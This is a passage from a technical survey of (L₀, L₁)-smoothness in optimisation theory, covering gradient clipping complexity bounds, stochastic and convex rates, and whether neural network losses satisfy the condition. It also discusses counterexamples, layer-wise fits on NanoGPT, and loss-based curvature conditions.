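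With L₀ = 1, L₁ = 10, M = 1,000, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, clipping needs at most 202,000 steps, and the first term of that bound accounts for 200,000 of them. The lower bound for a fixed step size is about 1.57 million steps.

The proof of the lower bound uses two functions, one steep and one shallow. Their steep function has curvature L₁ at its minimum, where the gradient is zero, so it satisfies the condition only if L₀ ≥ L₁. For L₀ = 1 and L₁ = 10, the function

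(e^(10|x|) − 10|x| − 1)/100

can replace it, since its curvature is exactly 1 plus 10 times the size of its slope. The slope reaches 1,000 at x = 0.921. From there, any step size above 0.00184 sends gradient descent to a point farther from the minimum on the other side, and the run diverges. The shallow function is V-shaped with a rounded bottom and a slope of 0.02 on both sides. From a loss gap of 1, the start is about 49 units from the rounded part. A step size of 0.00184 covers 0.000037 units per step, so the trip takes about 1.34 million steps. This is the corrected lower bound for the example.

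Clipped gradient descent with step size 0.1 and threshold 0.1 works on both functions, taking about 100 steps on the steep one and 25,000 on the shallow one.

However, the two functions start with very different loss gaps, which weakens the comparison. A slope of 1,000 on the steep function corresponds to a loss gap of about 100. *Convex and Non-convex Optimization Under Generalized Smoothness* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2023) shows that the loss gap limits M. With L₀ = 1, L₁ = 10 and a gap of 1, its inequality allows a gradient norm of at most about 40, so no single function with these constants can have M = 1,000. If both functions start at a gap of 1, the construction rules out only step sizes above 0.089 and gives a lower bound of about 28,000 steps, close to the number clipping needs on the shallow function. If both start at a gap of 100, clipping needs at most 20.2 million steps and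 a fixed step size needs at least 136 million.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that clipping can be "arbitrarily faster" than a fixed step size. Li and colleagues reply that the gain is at most a constant factor, since gradient descent with a fixed step size also reaches an ε-stationary point in order 1/ε² steps. The constant does not depend on ε, but it can be large, depending on L₁ and the loss gap. For L₀ = 1, L₁ = 10 and a gap of 1, their theorem allows a step size of about 1/800 and guarantees ε = 0.01 after about 16 million steps, compared with 202,000 for clipping. Both figures are upper bounds, so their ratio does not measure the actual difference in speed.

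In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, clipping helped less on a network than on a toy function. On x⁴, starting from x = 30 with tuned settings, the final gradient was 0.36 with a fixed step size and about 10⁻⁸ with clipping. For a smaller LSTM on the Penn Treebank, clipping made the gradient about 3 times smaller, compared with the factor of about 5 predicted from constants estimated during the runs.

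That LSTM run was also far outside the theorem's settings. With the estimates L₀ = 5 and L₁ = 10, the theorem requires a step size of 0.02 and steps no longer than 0.01. The run used a step size of 10 and a clipping threshold of 0.25, so each clipped step was 2.5 long. The agreement in the size of the gain is encouraging evidence for the condition, but the theorem does not explain why this run was stable.

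### Curvature that grows faster than the gradient

Li and colleagues replace the linear limit with a general one,

‖∇²f(x)‖ ≤ ℓ(‖∇f(x)‖),

where ℓ is any continuous, non-decreasing function. The key requirement in the nonconvex case is that ℓ be sub-quadratic, meaning that ℓ(u)/u² goes to zero as u grows. This covers L₀ + L₁u and also powers such as u^1.5. For instance, e^(eˣ) is not (L₀, L₁)-smooth for any constants, but it satisfies the wider condition with any power slightly above 1.

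The reason for the quadratic limit lies in the inequality

‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ 2ℓ(2‖∇f(x)‖)(f(x) − f⋆).

If ℓ is sub-quadratic, the left side of the inequality eventually outgrows the right as the gradient norm increases, so the loss gap bounds the gradient norm. If ℓ(u) = L₂u², both sides grow at the same rate, and the inequality no longer bounds the gradient norm once the gap exceeds 1/(8L₂).

With a sub-quadratic ℓ, gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size never raises the loss, so the gradient norm stays below some constant G and the curvature near the trajectory stays below ℓ(2G). The standard proof then applies with L = ℓ(2G) and gives the classical 1/ε² rate. The Adam theorem by Li, Jadbabaie and Rakhlin uses the same idea.

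The guarantee fails when the growth is exactly quadratic. For L₂Δ ≥ 10 and any fixed step size, Li and colleagues construct a function on which gradient descent either never reaches a gradient norm of 1 or takes at least e^(L₂Δ/8)/6 steps. At L₂Δ = 200, this lower bound is about 12 billion steps.

### Noisy gradients

For stochastic gradients, Zhang and colleagues assume that the distance between the stochastic and the full gradient is at most τ with probability one, at every parameter value. This assumption is much stronger than bounded variance. Clipped SGD then reaches an ε-stationary point in order 1/ε⁴ steps, but the leading term again depends on L₁. For L₀ = 1, L₁ = 10, Δ = 1, τ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 290 billion steps. They prove no separate lower bound for SGD, so they support the claim that clipping helps in the noisy case only by comparing upper bounds and by the example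 with exact gradients.

Li and colleagues assume only bounded variance and prove the 1/ε⁴ rate for plain SGD, without clipping, for any sub-quadratic ℓ. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, and a smaller δ requires a smaller step size. Satisfying the condition therefore does not by itself make clipping necessary.

Liang and Luo (2026), in *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points*, determined the best possible rate in October 2026. They assume unbiased gradients whose noise has a p-th moment of at most σᵖ, for some p between 1 and 2, which allows infinite variance when p is below 2. Up to constants, and for small enough ε, the optimal number of stochastic gradients is

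(L₀Δ/ε² + L₁Δ/ε) · ((σ/ε)^(p/(p−1)) + 1).

The first factor is the number of steps needed with exact gradients, and the second is roughly the number of stochastic gradients one must average per step to reduce the noise to size ε. With p = 2 and σ = 1, the example requires 11,000 steps and 10,000 gradients per step, or about 110 million gradients if we ignore constants. Normalised SGD, which divides each averaged gradient by its length, attains this rate.

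The lower bound applies to every randomised method that uses only stochastic gradients. The proof uses a hard function for which each gradient reveals at most one new coordinate, and often none. Its building blocks include the hyperbolic tangent, whose curvature is at most twice its slope, so the function becomes less curved as it flattens out. The term L₁Δ/ε is unavoidable for all these methods, but the term L₀Δ/ε² is larger once ε is below L₀/L₁.

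Liang and Luo also show that if the only assumption is that the condition holds for the loss on each training example, methods that query one example at a time have no finite worst-case bound independent of the number of parameters. One difficulty is that averaging does not preserve the constants. For every c > 0, the functions ceˣ and ce⁻ˣ are both (0, 1)-smooth, but at x = 0 their average has zero gradient and curvature c, which can be arbitrarily large.

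### Convex losses

On a convex loss, the aim is a small loss gap rather than a small gradient, and the distance R from the start to a minimiser replaces Δ. A fixed step size can work very badly here. The function eˣ + e⁻ˣ is (2, 1)-smooth, but its slope at x = 20 is about 485 million, and a step size suited to that slope would be far too small near the minimum.

Gorbunov, Tupitsa and colleagues (2024), in *Methods for Convex $(L_0,L_1)$-Smooth Optimization*, prove that gradient descent with a step size proportional to 1/(L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖) needs at most order max{L₀R²/ε, L₁²R²} steps. Their proof does not require the loss to be L-smooth as well, which earlier analyses of clipping had assumed. While the gradient norm is at least L₀/L₁, each step reduces the squared distance to the minimiser by a fixed amount proportional to 1/L₁². The squared distance starts at R², so this phase lasts at most order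 L₁²R² steps. The gradient norm never rises, so once it falls below L₀/L₁ it stays there, and the method then behaves like gradient descent on a 2L₀-smooth loss.

With random batches, clipping biases the update because the same batch determines both the direction and how much to shorten it. Gaash, Levy and Carmon (2025), in *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex $(L_0,L_1)$-Smooth Functions*, avoid this bias by drawing two independent batches at each step, one to set the clipping factor and the other to compute the gradient. Assuming sub-Gaussian noise of size σ, they prove a bound that holds with high probability and, up to logarithmic factors, equals the usual rate for L₀-smooth losses plus an extra term of order (L₁R)².

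*Descending Everest, Part I* (Rudomanov, Fomin and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimal rate for exact gradients, up to logarithmic factors. Its method leaves the steep region by searching for a suitable step size at each iteration, then switches to accelerated gradient descent, which uses momentum to reduce the dependence on ε from 1/ε to 1/√ε. The bound for an earlier accelerated method by Gorbunov and colleagues grows exponentially with L₁R.

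The last column of the table uses L₀ = 1, L₁ = 10, R = 10, a target loss gap of ε = 0.01 and, where there is noise, σ = 1. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Result | Gradients | Order of the bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbunov and colleagues | exact | L₀R²/ε + (L₁R)² | 10,000 + 10,000 |
| Rudomanov and colleagues | exact | √(L₀R²/ε) + L₁R | 100 + 100 |
| Gaash and colleagues | sub-Gaussian noise | L₀R²/ε + σ²R²/ε² + (L₁R)² | 10,000 + 1,000,000 + 10,000 |

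The theorem by Gaash and colleagues has constants large enough to matter in practice. It requires at least (64L₁R)² steps, which is 41 million in the example, and a logarithmic factor increases this further. In their experiments, clipping helped, but drawing a second batch did not seem to.

### Other ways to measure length

The condition and the clipping rule both use the Euclidean norm. *Generalized Gradient Norm Clipping & Non-Euclidean $(L_0,L_1)$-Smoothness* (2025) extends them to any norm. Pethick, Xie and colleagues measure parameter changes in the chosen norm and gradients in its dual norm. The dual norm of the gradient is the largest rate of change of the loss over all directions of length 1 in the chosen norm.

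If a step's length is measured by its largest coordinate in absolute value, the dual norm of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The method then changes every coordinate by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry, and clipping limits that amount. If a weight matrix's step is measured by its largest singular value, the update has the same form as Muon's. With a constant step size, Muon can keep overshooting a minimum because its steps stay the same length near it. The clipped version takes shorter steps once the gradient is small.

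Pethick and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, order L₀Δ/ε² + L₁Δ/ε steps are enough in any norm. This matches the optimal rate that Liang and Luo later established for the Euclidean norm. For noisy gradients, Pethick and colleagues average past gradients through momentum and obtain the 1/ε⁴ rate. The constants L₀ and L₁ depend on the norm, so methods with the same formula can differ in speed on a given network.

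### Estimating L₀ and L₁ during the run

Most of these methods need L₀ and L₁ to set the step size or the threshold, and nobody knows them for a large network. Gaash and colleagues replace L₁ with the largest value their theorem permits for a run of T steps, but their basic method still requires L₀, R and σ.

An older rule for convex losses is the Polyak step size, (f(x) − f⋆)/‖∇f(x)‖². *Parameter-free Clipped Gradient Descent Meets Polyak* (Takezawa, Bao and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is never below a quarter of the clipped step size min{1/L₀, 1/(L₁‖∇f‖)}, so it adapts to L₀ and L₁ without requiring their values. It does require the minimum loss f⋆. The paper's alternative replaces f⋆ with a lower bound such as zero and divides the step size by √T, which slows the rate from 1/T to 1/√T. The proofs also assume that the loss is L-smooth, although L does not appear in the leading term.

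*Adaptive Normalized Gradient Method for $(L_0,L_1)$-smooth Problems* (Okazaki, Yagishita and Hino, October 2026) presents a method that estimates both L₀ and L₁. The method keeps a region of pairs (L₀, L₁) that are consistent with the run so far. At each step it chooses the pair in this region with the smallest L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖, tries the corresponding step, and measures the curvature along it from the loss values. If the curvature is much higher than predicted, the method rejects the step and removes the pairs that predicted too little curvature. Each rejection removes at least a fixed share of the region, measured on a logarithmic scale, which limits the number of rejections.

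The function x⁴ shows why a region of (L₀, L₁) pairs is more useful than a single pair. At a gradient of 1,000, the pair L₀ = 1 and L₁ = 4 limits the curvature to 4,001, while L₀ ≈ 159 and L₁ ≈ 0.32 limit it to 476, which is the true curvature. At a gradient of 0.5, the first pair gives a limit of 3 and the second a limit of about 159. Choosing the better pair for the current gradient allows much longer steps than the other pair would.

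Okazaki and colleagues prove that the method needs on the order of L₀Δ/ε² + L₁Δ/ε steps on nonconvex losses, the same as if the best constants had been supplied in advance. On convex losses it needs on the order of L₀R²/ε + L₁R ln(Δ/ε) steps. They tested it on a regression model for bicycle rentals and on recovering a signal from squared measurements, but not on neural networks. On the rental data, clipped gradient descent performed poorly with theoretical values of L₀ and L₁ because they were far larger than necessary for the run.

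The method relies on exact gradients and loss values, and it never accepts a step that raises the loss. Okazaki and colleagues warn that this could trap it at poor stationary points in neural network training. It would also rule out the temporary increases in loss that Cohen, Kaur and colleagues observed at the edge of stability.

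## Do neural networks satisfy (L0, L1)-smoothness?

Neural networks do not satisfy (L₀, L₁)-smoothness at every parameter value. Even very small networks have points with zero gradient and arbitrarily large curvature. However, several groups have found that curvature and gradient size rise and fall together along training paths, and have fitted values of L₀ and L₁ that closely match this pattern. These experiments test the inequality only along particular runs, while most theorems assume it everywhere. The fits also depend on how the optimiser moves, and some of them might look the same even if the loss had no curvature.

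### Zero gradient, unlimited curvature

The network with two weights and loss ½(uv − 1)² is enough to show that the condition fails. On the curve uv = 1 the gradient is zero, so the condition reduces to

u² + v² ≤ L₀.

The left side is unbounded along the curve, while the L₁ term is zero there, so no choice of L₁ makes the inequality hold. The more general condition of Li, Qian and colleagues, which bounds the curvature by a function ℓ of the gradient norm, also fails because it would require u² + v² ≤ ℓ(0). The loss is constant along the curve too, so a bound that depends only on the loss also fails.

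Cooper (2024), in *A Theoretical Study of the (L0,L1)-Smoothness Condition in Deep Learning*, found that feedforward networks of depth at least 2 do not satisfy the condition under either squared error or cross-entropy loss. Experiments on the same class of networks in the companion paper, *An empirical study of the (L0,L1)-smoothness condition*, were consistent with this result.

Perhaps a faster-growing limit would work. Patel and Varner considered every condition of the form

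‖∇²f(x)‖ ≤ C₀ + C₁‖∇f(x)‖^ρ,

where ρ = 0 gives L-smoothness and ρ = 1 gives (L₀, L₁)-smoothness. Some authors use the average of ‖∇f‖^ρ along the segment between two points instead of its value at one point, and Patel and Varner proved that the two versions are equivalent. For every ρ > 0, some functions meet the condition without being L-smooth. All these conditions are stricter than local Lipschitz continuity, which only asks for some Lipschitz constant near each point.

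They then tested the conditions on the linear classifier with four weights in a chain and no penalty. At the weights (1/n, 1, 1, n ln n), the gradient norm grows like ln n, but the curvature grows at least like n(ln n)², which is faster than any power ρ of the gradient norm. Raising n from 1,000 to 1,000,000 doubles the gradient norm from 6.9 to 13.8 but increases the second derivative with respect to the first weight from 47,600 to about 190 million. Of the conditions they compared, only local Lipschitz continuity holds for this classifier and its wider and deeper versions.

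A small change to these points rules out bounding the curvature by any function of the gradient norm, not only by powers of it. At (ln n/n, 1, 1, n), the gradient norm stays close to 1 for large n while the curvature is at least about n.

### Do the counterexamples matter on a sublevel set?

Some theorems need the inequality to hold only in part of the space. The clipping theorem of Zhang and colleagues assumes it near the set of points whose loss is at most the starting loss. With exact gradients and the theorem's settings, clipped gradient descent never leaves this set.

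The examples above are still counterexamples. The whole curve uv = 1 has zero loss, so it lies in every sublevel set. At Patel and Varner's points the loss is ln(1 + 1/n), which goes to zero, so every sublevel set contains all but finitely many of them.

Adding a penalty on the weights changes the answer. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025) considers the loss

½(uσ(v))² + (λ₁/2)u² + (λ₂/2)v²,

where the activation function σ is zero at zero but has a nonzero slope there, as tanh does. At the points (u, 0), the gradient norm is λ₁|u| and one second derivative is σ′(0)²u² + λ₂. For tanh with λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.01, moving from u = 100 to u = 1,000 raises the gradient norm from 1 to 10 and the curvature from 10,000 to 1 million. The condition therefore fails over the whole space. But the loss at these points is λ₁u²/2, which also grows without limit, so any given sublevel set contains them only up to some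 value of u.

The penalised classifier of Patel and colleagues behaves similarly. At (0, t, t, t) its curvature is roughly twice the square of its gradient norm, but the penalty raises the loss by 1.5t².

A penalty on every weight makes each sublevel set bounded. If the activations are also smooth, the loss is L-smooth near that set, so a theorem that needs the inequality only there applies even with L₁ = 0. However, the constant may be too large to be useful, as in the two-weight network.

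Requiring the layers to have weights of similar size is not enough either, as *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* proves for two-layer networks with linear or leaky-ReLU activations under a weak form of such balance. In the network with only two weights, exact balance would help, because the only minima with |u| = |v| are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the sharpness is 2. But with two hidden units, large contributions can cancel. Suppose the output is a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ and the target is 0, with a₁ = w₁ = w₂ = t and a₂ = −t. All four weights have the same size, and the loss and gradient are zero, but the sharpness is 4t².

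| Network and loss | Weights | Gradient norm | Curvature | Loss | In every sublevel set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weights, squared error | (u, 1/u) | 0 | u² + 1/u² | 0 | yes |
| Two hidden units, squared error | size t, cancelling | 0 | 4t² | 0 | yes |
| Four-weight classifier | (1/n, 1, 1, n ln n) | about ln n | at least about n(ln n)² | about 1/n | yes, for large n |
| Four-weight classifier with penalty | (0, t, t, t) | about t³/4 | about t⁶/8 | grows like 1.5t² | no |
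| Two layers with penalty | (u, 0) | λ₁\|u\| | about σ′(0)²u² | λ₁u²/2 | no |

Patel and Varner point out that optimisation methods used to enforce a decrease in loss at every step, so it mattered little whether a theorem assumed smoothness everywhere or only on sublevel sets. SGD and Adam do not enforce this decrease, and most analyses of such methods have gone back to assuming smoothness everywhere.

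### Fits along training runs

Zhang and colleagues based the condition on measurements of a recurrent language model. Crawshaw, Liu and colleagues (2022) extended the measurements to Transformers in *Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD*. They trained a two-layer model on the WikiText-2 text collection and a six-layer model to translate German into English, and plotted a local estimate of the gradient's Lipschitz constant against the gradient norm. Both models seemed to satisfy the condition during training.

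They then picked random coordinates in different layers and plotted the estimate for each against the size of its partial derivative. The coordinates had very different values of L₀ and L₁. Crawshaw and colleagues therefore gave each coordinate j its own pair:

|∂ⱼf(y) − ∂ⱼf(x)| ≤ (L₀,ⱼ/√d + L₁,ⱼ|∂ⱼf(x)|) · ‖y − x‖

for all x and y that are close enough together. Under this assumption they proved convergence for a relative of Adam that divides by an average of squared momentum and needs no clipping.

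Their theorem assumes the inequality at every x. It also assumes that each partial derivative is bounded on the starting sublevel set, which they consider mild because it holds whenever the set is bounded. This second assumption fails for the two-weight network without a penalty whenever the starting loss is positive. If u grows while the error uv − 1 stays fixed at a nonzero value, the loss stays the same, but the derivative with respect to v, (uv − 1)u, grows without bound in magnitude. They can drop the assumption when β₂ = 0, where the method uses only the sign of the momentum.

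Riabinin, Shulgin and colleagues (2025), in *Gluon*, fitted constants layer by layer. Write X for all the parameters and Xᵢ for the weight matrix of layer i. Their condition is

‖∇ᵢf(X) − ∇ᵢf(Y)‖ ≤ (L₀,ᵢ + L₁,ᵢ‖∇ᵢf(X)‖) · ‖Xᵢ − Yᵢ‖,

with a separate norm for each layer and the matching dual norm for its gradient. They trained NanoGPT, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 5,000 steps on the web text collection FineWeb. The optimiser was a version of Scion, a close relative of Muon. It moves each layer by a fixed distance at every step, however large or small the gradient is.

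For matrices in the transformer blocks, the norm was the largest singular value, rescaled for the matrix's shape. For the embedding matrix, which the model also used as its output layer, the norm was the largest entry in absolute value times the number of columns. At each step, Riabinin and colleagues divided the change in a layer's stochastic gradient by the distance the layer had moved. They then chose L₀,ᵢ and L₁,ᵢ to minimise the squared error of the fit, with an extra penalty for predictions that were too low.

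The fitted curves followed the measurements closely. L₀ was near zero in every measured layer, while L₁ was about 70 in the transformer blocks and 1.3 for the embedding. Ordinary Euclidean norms gave relative squared errors about ten times as large. In a run with AdamW, the embedding's L₁ was again smaller than that of the other layers, by a factor of 20 to 30.

Shulgin's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, extends this work and compares the fits with the best constant L for each layer. In most layers, allowing L₁ > 0 reduced the relative squared error more than tenfold. The error for the embedding was 0.0005, a typical deviation of about 2%, but the fit was loose for a few layers. Models with 355 million and 774 million parameters also had near-zero L₀ and large differences between layers.

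### How much of the fit comes from the step length?

The measurement itself can produce fits this good, because it subtracts gradients from two different batches. The difference therefore contains batch noise as well as the effect of curvature.

Suppose the loss had no curvature at all, and a layer's stochastic gradients g were independent, normally distributed noise. In any norm, the difference between two such gradients is on average √2 times as long as either one. If the layer moves a distance t at every step, the measured ratio is then about

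√2‖g‖/t.

This is an (L₀, L₁) pattern with L₀ = 0 and L₁ = √2/t.

| Layers | Step length t | Fitted L₁ | √2/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer blocks | 0.018 | about 70 | 79 |
| Embedding and output | 1.08 | about 1.3 | 1.31 |

So pure noise would give nearly the same constants. A correlation of about 0.2 between successive gradients would lower the constant from 79 to 70. Noise would also account for the gap between the two kinds of layer, since the step lengths differ by a factor of 60 and the fitted constants by a factor of 54. It could also explain why the fit was so close for the embedding, which is the largest matrix in the model, because the relative variation in a noise vector's length is smaller when the vector has more entries.

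Riabinin and colleagues were also encouraged that the step lengths from their theorem are close to the tuned ones. With L₀ near zero, the recommended step length is 1/L₁, which is 0.014 for the transformer blocks and 0.77 for the embedding, compared with tuned values of 0.018 and 1.08. But if noise dominates the measurement, 1/L₁ equals t/√2, which is the step length used in the run, reduced by 29%. Shulgin's thesis claims only that the theory captures the relative sizes of the tuned steps across layers, but the same objection applies.

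None of this proves that noise caused the fit. A second run with half the step length would help test this, because the fitted L₁ should double if it comes from noise and stay about the same if it is a fixed property of the loss.

Shulgin also asks whether the pattern is an artefact of Scion's trajectory, and cites the AdamW run as evidence that it is not. AdamW follows a different trajectory, but the estimator is the same. AdamW divides by the typical size of past gradients, so its step length depends only weakly on the current gradient, and noise would again make the ratio roughly proportional to the gradient norm. The step length also differs between layers when each layer has its own norm. Plain SGD would be a more revealing comparison. Its steps have length η‖g‖, so pure noise would give a constant ratio of √2/η and make the loss appear L-smooth.

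Computing both gradients on the same batch, as Tran and colleagues did for their smoothness measurements, removes this source of error, and so does using the full gradient. Riabinin and colleagues used the full gradient for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, without momentum, and found that a fit with L₀ = 0 still worked approximately. L₁ was about 3 for most groups of parameters and about 0.03 for the weights of the final classification layer. This result is better evidence than the language model run because batch noise cannot explain it.

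A fixed step length still limits what such a fit can show. The change between two gradients is never longer than the sum of their lengths. If successive gradients have similar norms, the ratio therefore cannot exceed about 2‖∇ᵢf‖/t, whatever the loss looks like. The inequality then holds automatically along the run with L₀ = 0 and L₁ = 2/t. The descent lemma behind the theorem guarantees that layer i contributes a decrease of at least

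t‖∇ᵢf‖(1 − L₁t/2),

which is zero at L₁ = 2/t. A fit supports the theorem only if L₁ is clearly below this value.

The edge of stability suggests that training may often operate near this limit. Chen and colleagues found that for Muon without momentum, the curvature divided by a norm of the gradient settles near 2/η. Curvature is then proportional to the gradient norm, as in a fit with L₀ = 0 and L₁ = 2/η. For gradient descent, whose steps shrink with the gradient, the corresponding limit is the constant 2/η. The same loss could therefore appear L-smooth under one optimiser and (L₀, L₁)-smooth under another. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues saw the correlation in ResNet-20 only with clipping and a large step size, since clipped steps, like Muon's, have a fixed length.

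### From a fitted run to a theorem

The layer-wise condition is especially hard to justify for all parameter values. The only distance on its right side is the distance between X and Y in layer i. If X and Y differ only in some other layer, the right side is zero, so the gradient for layer i must be the same at both points. In the two-weight network, the derivative with respect to u is (uv − 1)v, which is 0 at (1, 0) and 2 at (1, 2), although u is the same at both points. The condition can hold for all X and Y only if the loss is a sum of separate functions, one for each layer, and this remains true if the condition is required only for nearby pairs.

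Riabinin and colleagues state the condition for all pairs of points, but they note that their proofs use it only between consecutive iterates, where every layer normally moves, and this is close to what they measured. The descent lemma also needs the inequality to hold between an iterate and each point on the way to the next one, and comparing the two endpoints does not test this. Gruntkowska, Tovmasyan and colleagues (2025), in *Error Feedback for Muon and Friends*, have since proved convergence under layer-wise (L₀, L₁)-smoothness for a distributed version of Muon that compresses the messages between machines.

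A value of L₀ near zero also needs care, because it improves the guarantee from order 1/ε² steps to order 1/ε with exact gradients. If L₀ were exactly zero, a single stationary point would force the gradient to be zero everywhere, so any loss with an ordinary minimum needs L₀ > 0. For example, 50x² has curvature 100 at x = 0, where its gradient is zero, so L₀ must be at least 100. A run whose measured gradients never become small provides little evidence about L₀, yet L₀ determines the number of steps when ε is small.

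When gradients are noisy, the smoothness condition must also hold on paths that the observed run didn't take, because a theorem about SGD averages over all the batch sequences that training could have drawn. A fit describes only the path of one completed run, but the user must choose the step size before training begins.

Constants that hold for one run may not hold for a run from another starting point. When gradient descent starts at (1, 0) in the two-weight network and uses a safe step size, the curvature never exceeds 5.2, so L₀ = 5.2 and L₁ = 0 satisfy the condition throughout the run. From (10, 0), gradient descent with small steps ends near a minimum where the sharpness is about 100. The gradient is zero at that minimum, so the condition fails there with L₀ = 5.2, whatever the value of L₁.

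## Can a usable smoothness condition be derived from the network itself?

Constants fitted to one training run may not hold for the next, so several groups have derived a limit on the curvature from the structure of the network instead. Their conditions either restrict the network or its weights, or lead to step sizes far too small for practical use.

### Wide networks that stay close to their starting point

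A very wide network can fit its training data while each weight barely moves. Take m hidden units with weights aⱼ and wⱼ, input 1 and output

F = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ.

Suppose every weight starts at 1 or −1, with signs chosen so that the terms cancel and F = 0, and suppose the target is 1. Moving every weight by 1/(2√m) in the right direction is enough to reach it. For m = 10,000, each weight moves by 0.005, and the parameter vector, which starts with length 141, moves by 0.71. Within a distance of 1 from the start, the gradient of F has length about 1.41 and changes by at most 0.01. The curvature of ½(F − 1)² therefore stays below 2.1 there, and the standard proof works with L = 2.1.

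The theory built on this observation is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It shows that gradient descent on a sufficiently wide network reaches zero training loss at an exponential rate, which is much stronger than convergence to a stationary point. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) states that the required width is typically a high-order polynomial in the number of training examples, the depth, and the inverse of the angle between data points. Even a width equal to the square of the number of examples would mean 2.5 billion units per layer for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

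The small weight changes that keep the curvature bounded also rule out substantial feature learning, in which hidden units change to detect patterns useful for the task. If each weight moves by half a percent, the hidden units compute almost the same functions as they did at random initialisation, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Mu and Klabjan cite several studies in which networks trained in this "lazy" regime performed worse than networks that learn features.

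The features of a wide network stay nearly fixed only under some scalings. If the output above were divided by m instead of √m, each weight would have to move by roughly half its size, regardless of the number of units. Wide networks can therefore learn features under other scalings, but then we can no longer derive the smoothness constant by arguing that the weights barely move.

### Curvature bounded by the loss

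Two papers from 2025 let the curvature vary with the height of the loss. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, by Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, uses the condition

‖∇²f(x)‖ ≤ H₀ + H₁(f(x) − f⋆).

Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence*, allow any positive power ρ of the loss gap:

‖∇²f(x)‖ ≤ K₀ + K_ρ(f(x) − f⋆)^ρ.

Both are function-value smoothness conditions, which are weaker than the corresponding gradient conditions. Every (L₀, L₁)-smooth loss with a lower bound satisfies the condition with ρ = 1. If the curvature grows like the gradient norm to a power p below 2, the loss satisfies it with ρ = p/(2 − p).

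The difference matters for losses with many stationary points. Liu and colleagues give the example f(x) = 2x + x sin x for x ≥ 0 and f(x) = 2(eˣ − 1) for x < 0. This function has infinitely many stationary points, and the curvature at them grows roughly like x, so no function of the gradient norm can bound the curvature. But the loss also grows at least like x, and the curvature never exceeds the loss gap, so the function-value condition holds with K₀ = 0 and K₁ = 1.

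If two functions satisfy the condition with ρ = 1, so does their sum. This is convenient for a loss that averages over training examples.

### The two-weight network again

The network with loss ½(uv − 1)² has unbounded sharpness along the curve uv = 1, where the loss is zero, so no function of the loss value can bound its sharpness over the whole space.

The answer changes if the two weights are equal. For u = v ≥ 1, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 3u² − 1. The loss is ½(u² − 1)², so u² = 1 + √(2f), and the sharpness is

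2 + 3√(2f).

Since √(2f) is at most f + ½, the condition holds on this line with H₀ = 3.5 and H₁ = 3. A large weight now implies a large error, because no small weight compensates for it.

Equal weights are the simplest case of balance. For a linear network with output W₁W₂⋯W_k z on input z, the weights are strongly balanced if

WᵢᵀWᵢ = Wᵢ₊₁Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ for every pair of neighbouring layers.

Alimisis and colleagues prove that the function-value condition with ρ = 1 holds at all strongly balanced weights of such a network when the loss is squared error and the input data have full rank. They first bound the Hessian norm by powers of the weight norm, then show that balanced layers cannot cancel one another, so large weights produce a large output and hence a large loss.

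Requiring only that all layers have the same norm would not bound the sharpness. The earlier network whose two hidden units cancel has layers of equal norm, but its sharpness is unbounded at zero loss. Strong balance excludes such points because it requires that network's two weight vectors to be equal or opposite.

Gradient flow preserves strong balance in linear networks. In the two-weight network, it keeps u² − v² constant, so weights that start equal in size stay equal in size. But it does not create balance. If the weights start at (10, 0), u² − v² stays at 100. Ordinary random initialisation does not make neighbouring layers exactly balanced, and larger steps can unbalance matrices that start balanced.

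Nonlinear activations make the result weaker. With one leaky-ReLU layer just before the output, Alimisis and colleagues must assume that several forms of balance hold throughout training and that the singular values of the output layer have a lower bound. With more such layers, the loss gap must also be raised to a power that depends on depth.

### What a weight penalty changes

Adding (λ/2)(u² + v²) to the two-weight loss makes the condition true everywhere. The total loss f is now at least as large as the penalty, so u² + v² ≤ 2f/λ. Without the penalty, the curvature is at most 1.5(u² + v²) + 1, and the penalty adds λ. Hence

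‖∇²f‖ ≤ 1 + λ + 3f/λ.

With λ = 0.0001, the bound at the starting point (1, 0) is again about 15,000, although the actual curvature there is 1.6. At the minimum, where the penalised loss is about 0.0001, the bound is 4 and the curvature is 2. So the condition holds, but for most of the run the step sizes it implies are thousands of times smaller than necessary. The penalty also makes the weights more balanced, but at η = 0.1, halving u² − v² takes about 35,000 steps when the error is small.

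Alimisis and colleagues prove the condition with ρ = 1 for two-layer networks with an L2 penalty on both layers. Their proof covers squared error and binary cross-entropy, with activations that grow at most linearly and have bounded first and second derivatives. Deeper networks need a higher ρ. The curvature of a k-layer network can grow like the weight norm to the power 2k − 2, while the penalty grows only like the norm squared, which suggests ρ = k − 1. This agrees with the result of Liu and colleagues that the penalised classifier with four weights in a chain satisfies the condition for ρ ≥ 3. The constant also grows quickly. For four layers and λ = 0.0001, it contains a factor of (2/λ)³, or 8 × 10¹².

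### Training one layer

Keeping one layer fixed also avoids the curve of minima. *Convergence of Steepest Descent and Adam under Non-Uniform Smoothness* (Vaswani, Sun and Babanezhad, 2026) studies two-layer classifiers with fixed output weights. The activation must be smooth, with a slope between two positive constants, and the loss must resemble the exponential loss, whose first and second derivatives are proportional to its value. The curvature is then at most H₁ times the loss, with H₀ = 0.

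If a linear rule separates the two classes, the gradient norm is also at least a constant times the loss. Vaswani and colleagues prove that with exact gradients and a constant step size, Adam without its correction for starting from zero takes on the order of ln(1/ε) steps to reach a loss of ε. The same holds for RMSProp, which is Adam without gradient averaging. The proof does not assume convexity or bounded gradients.

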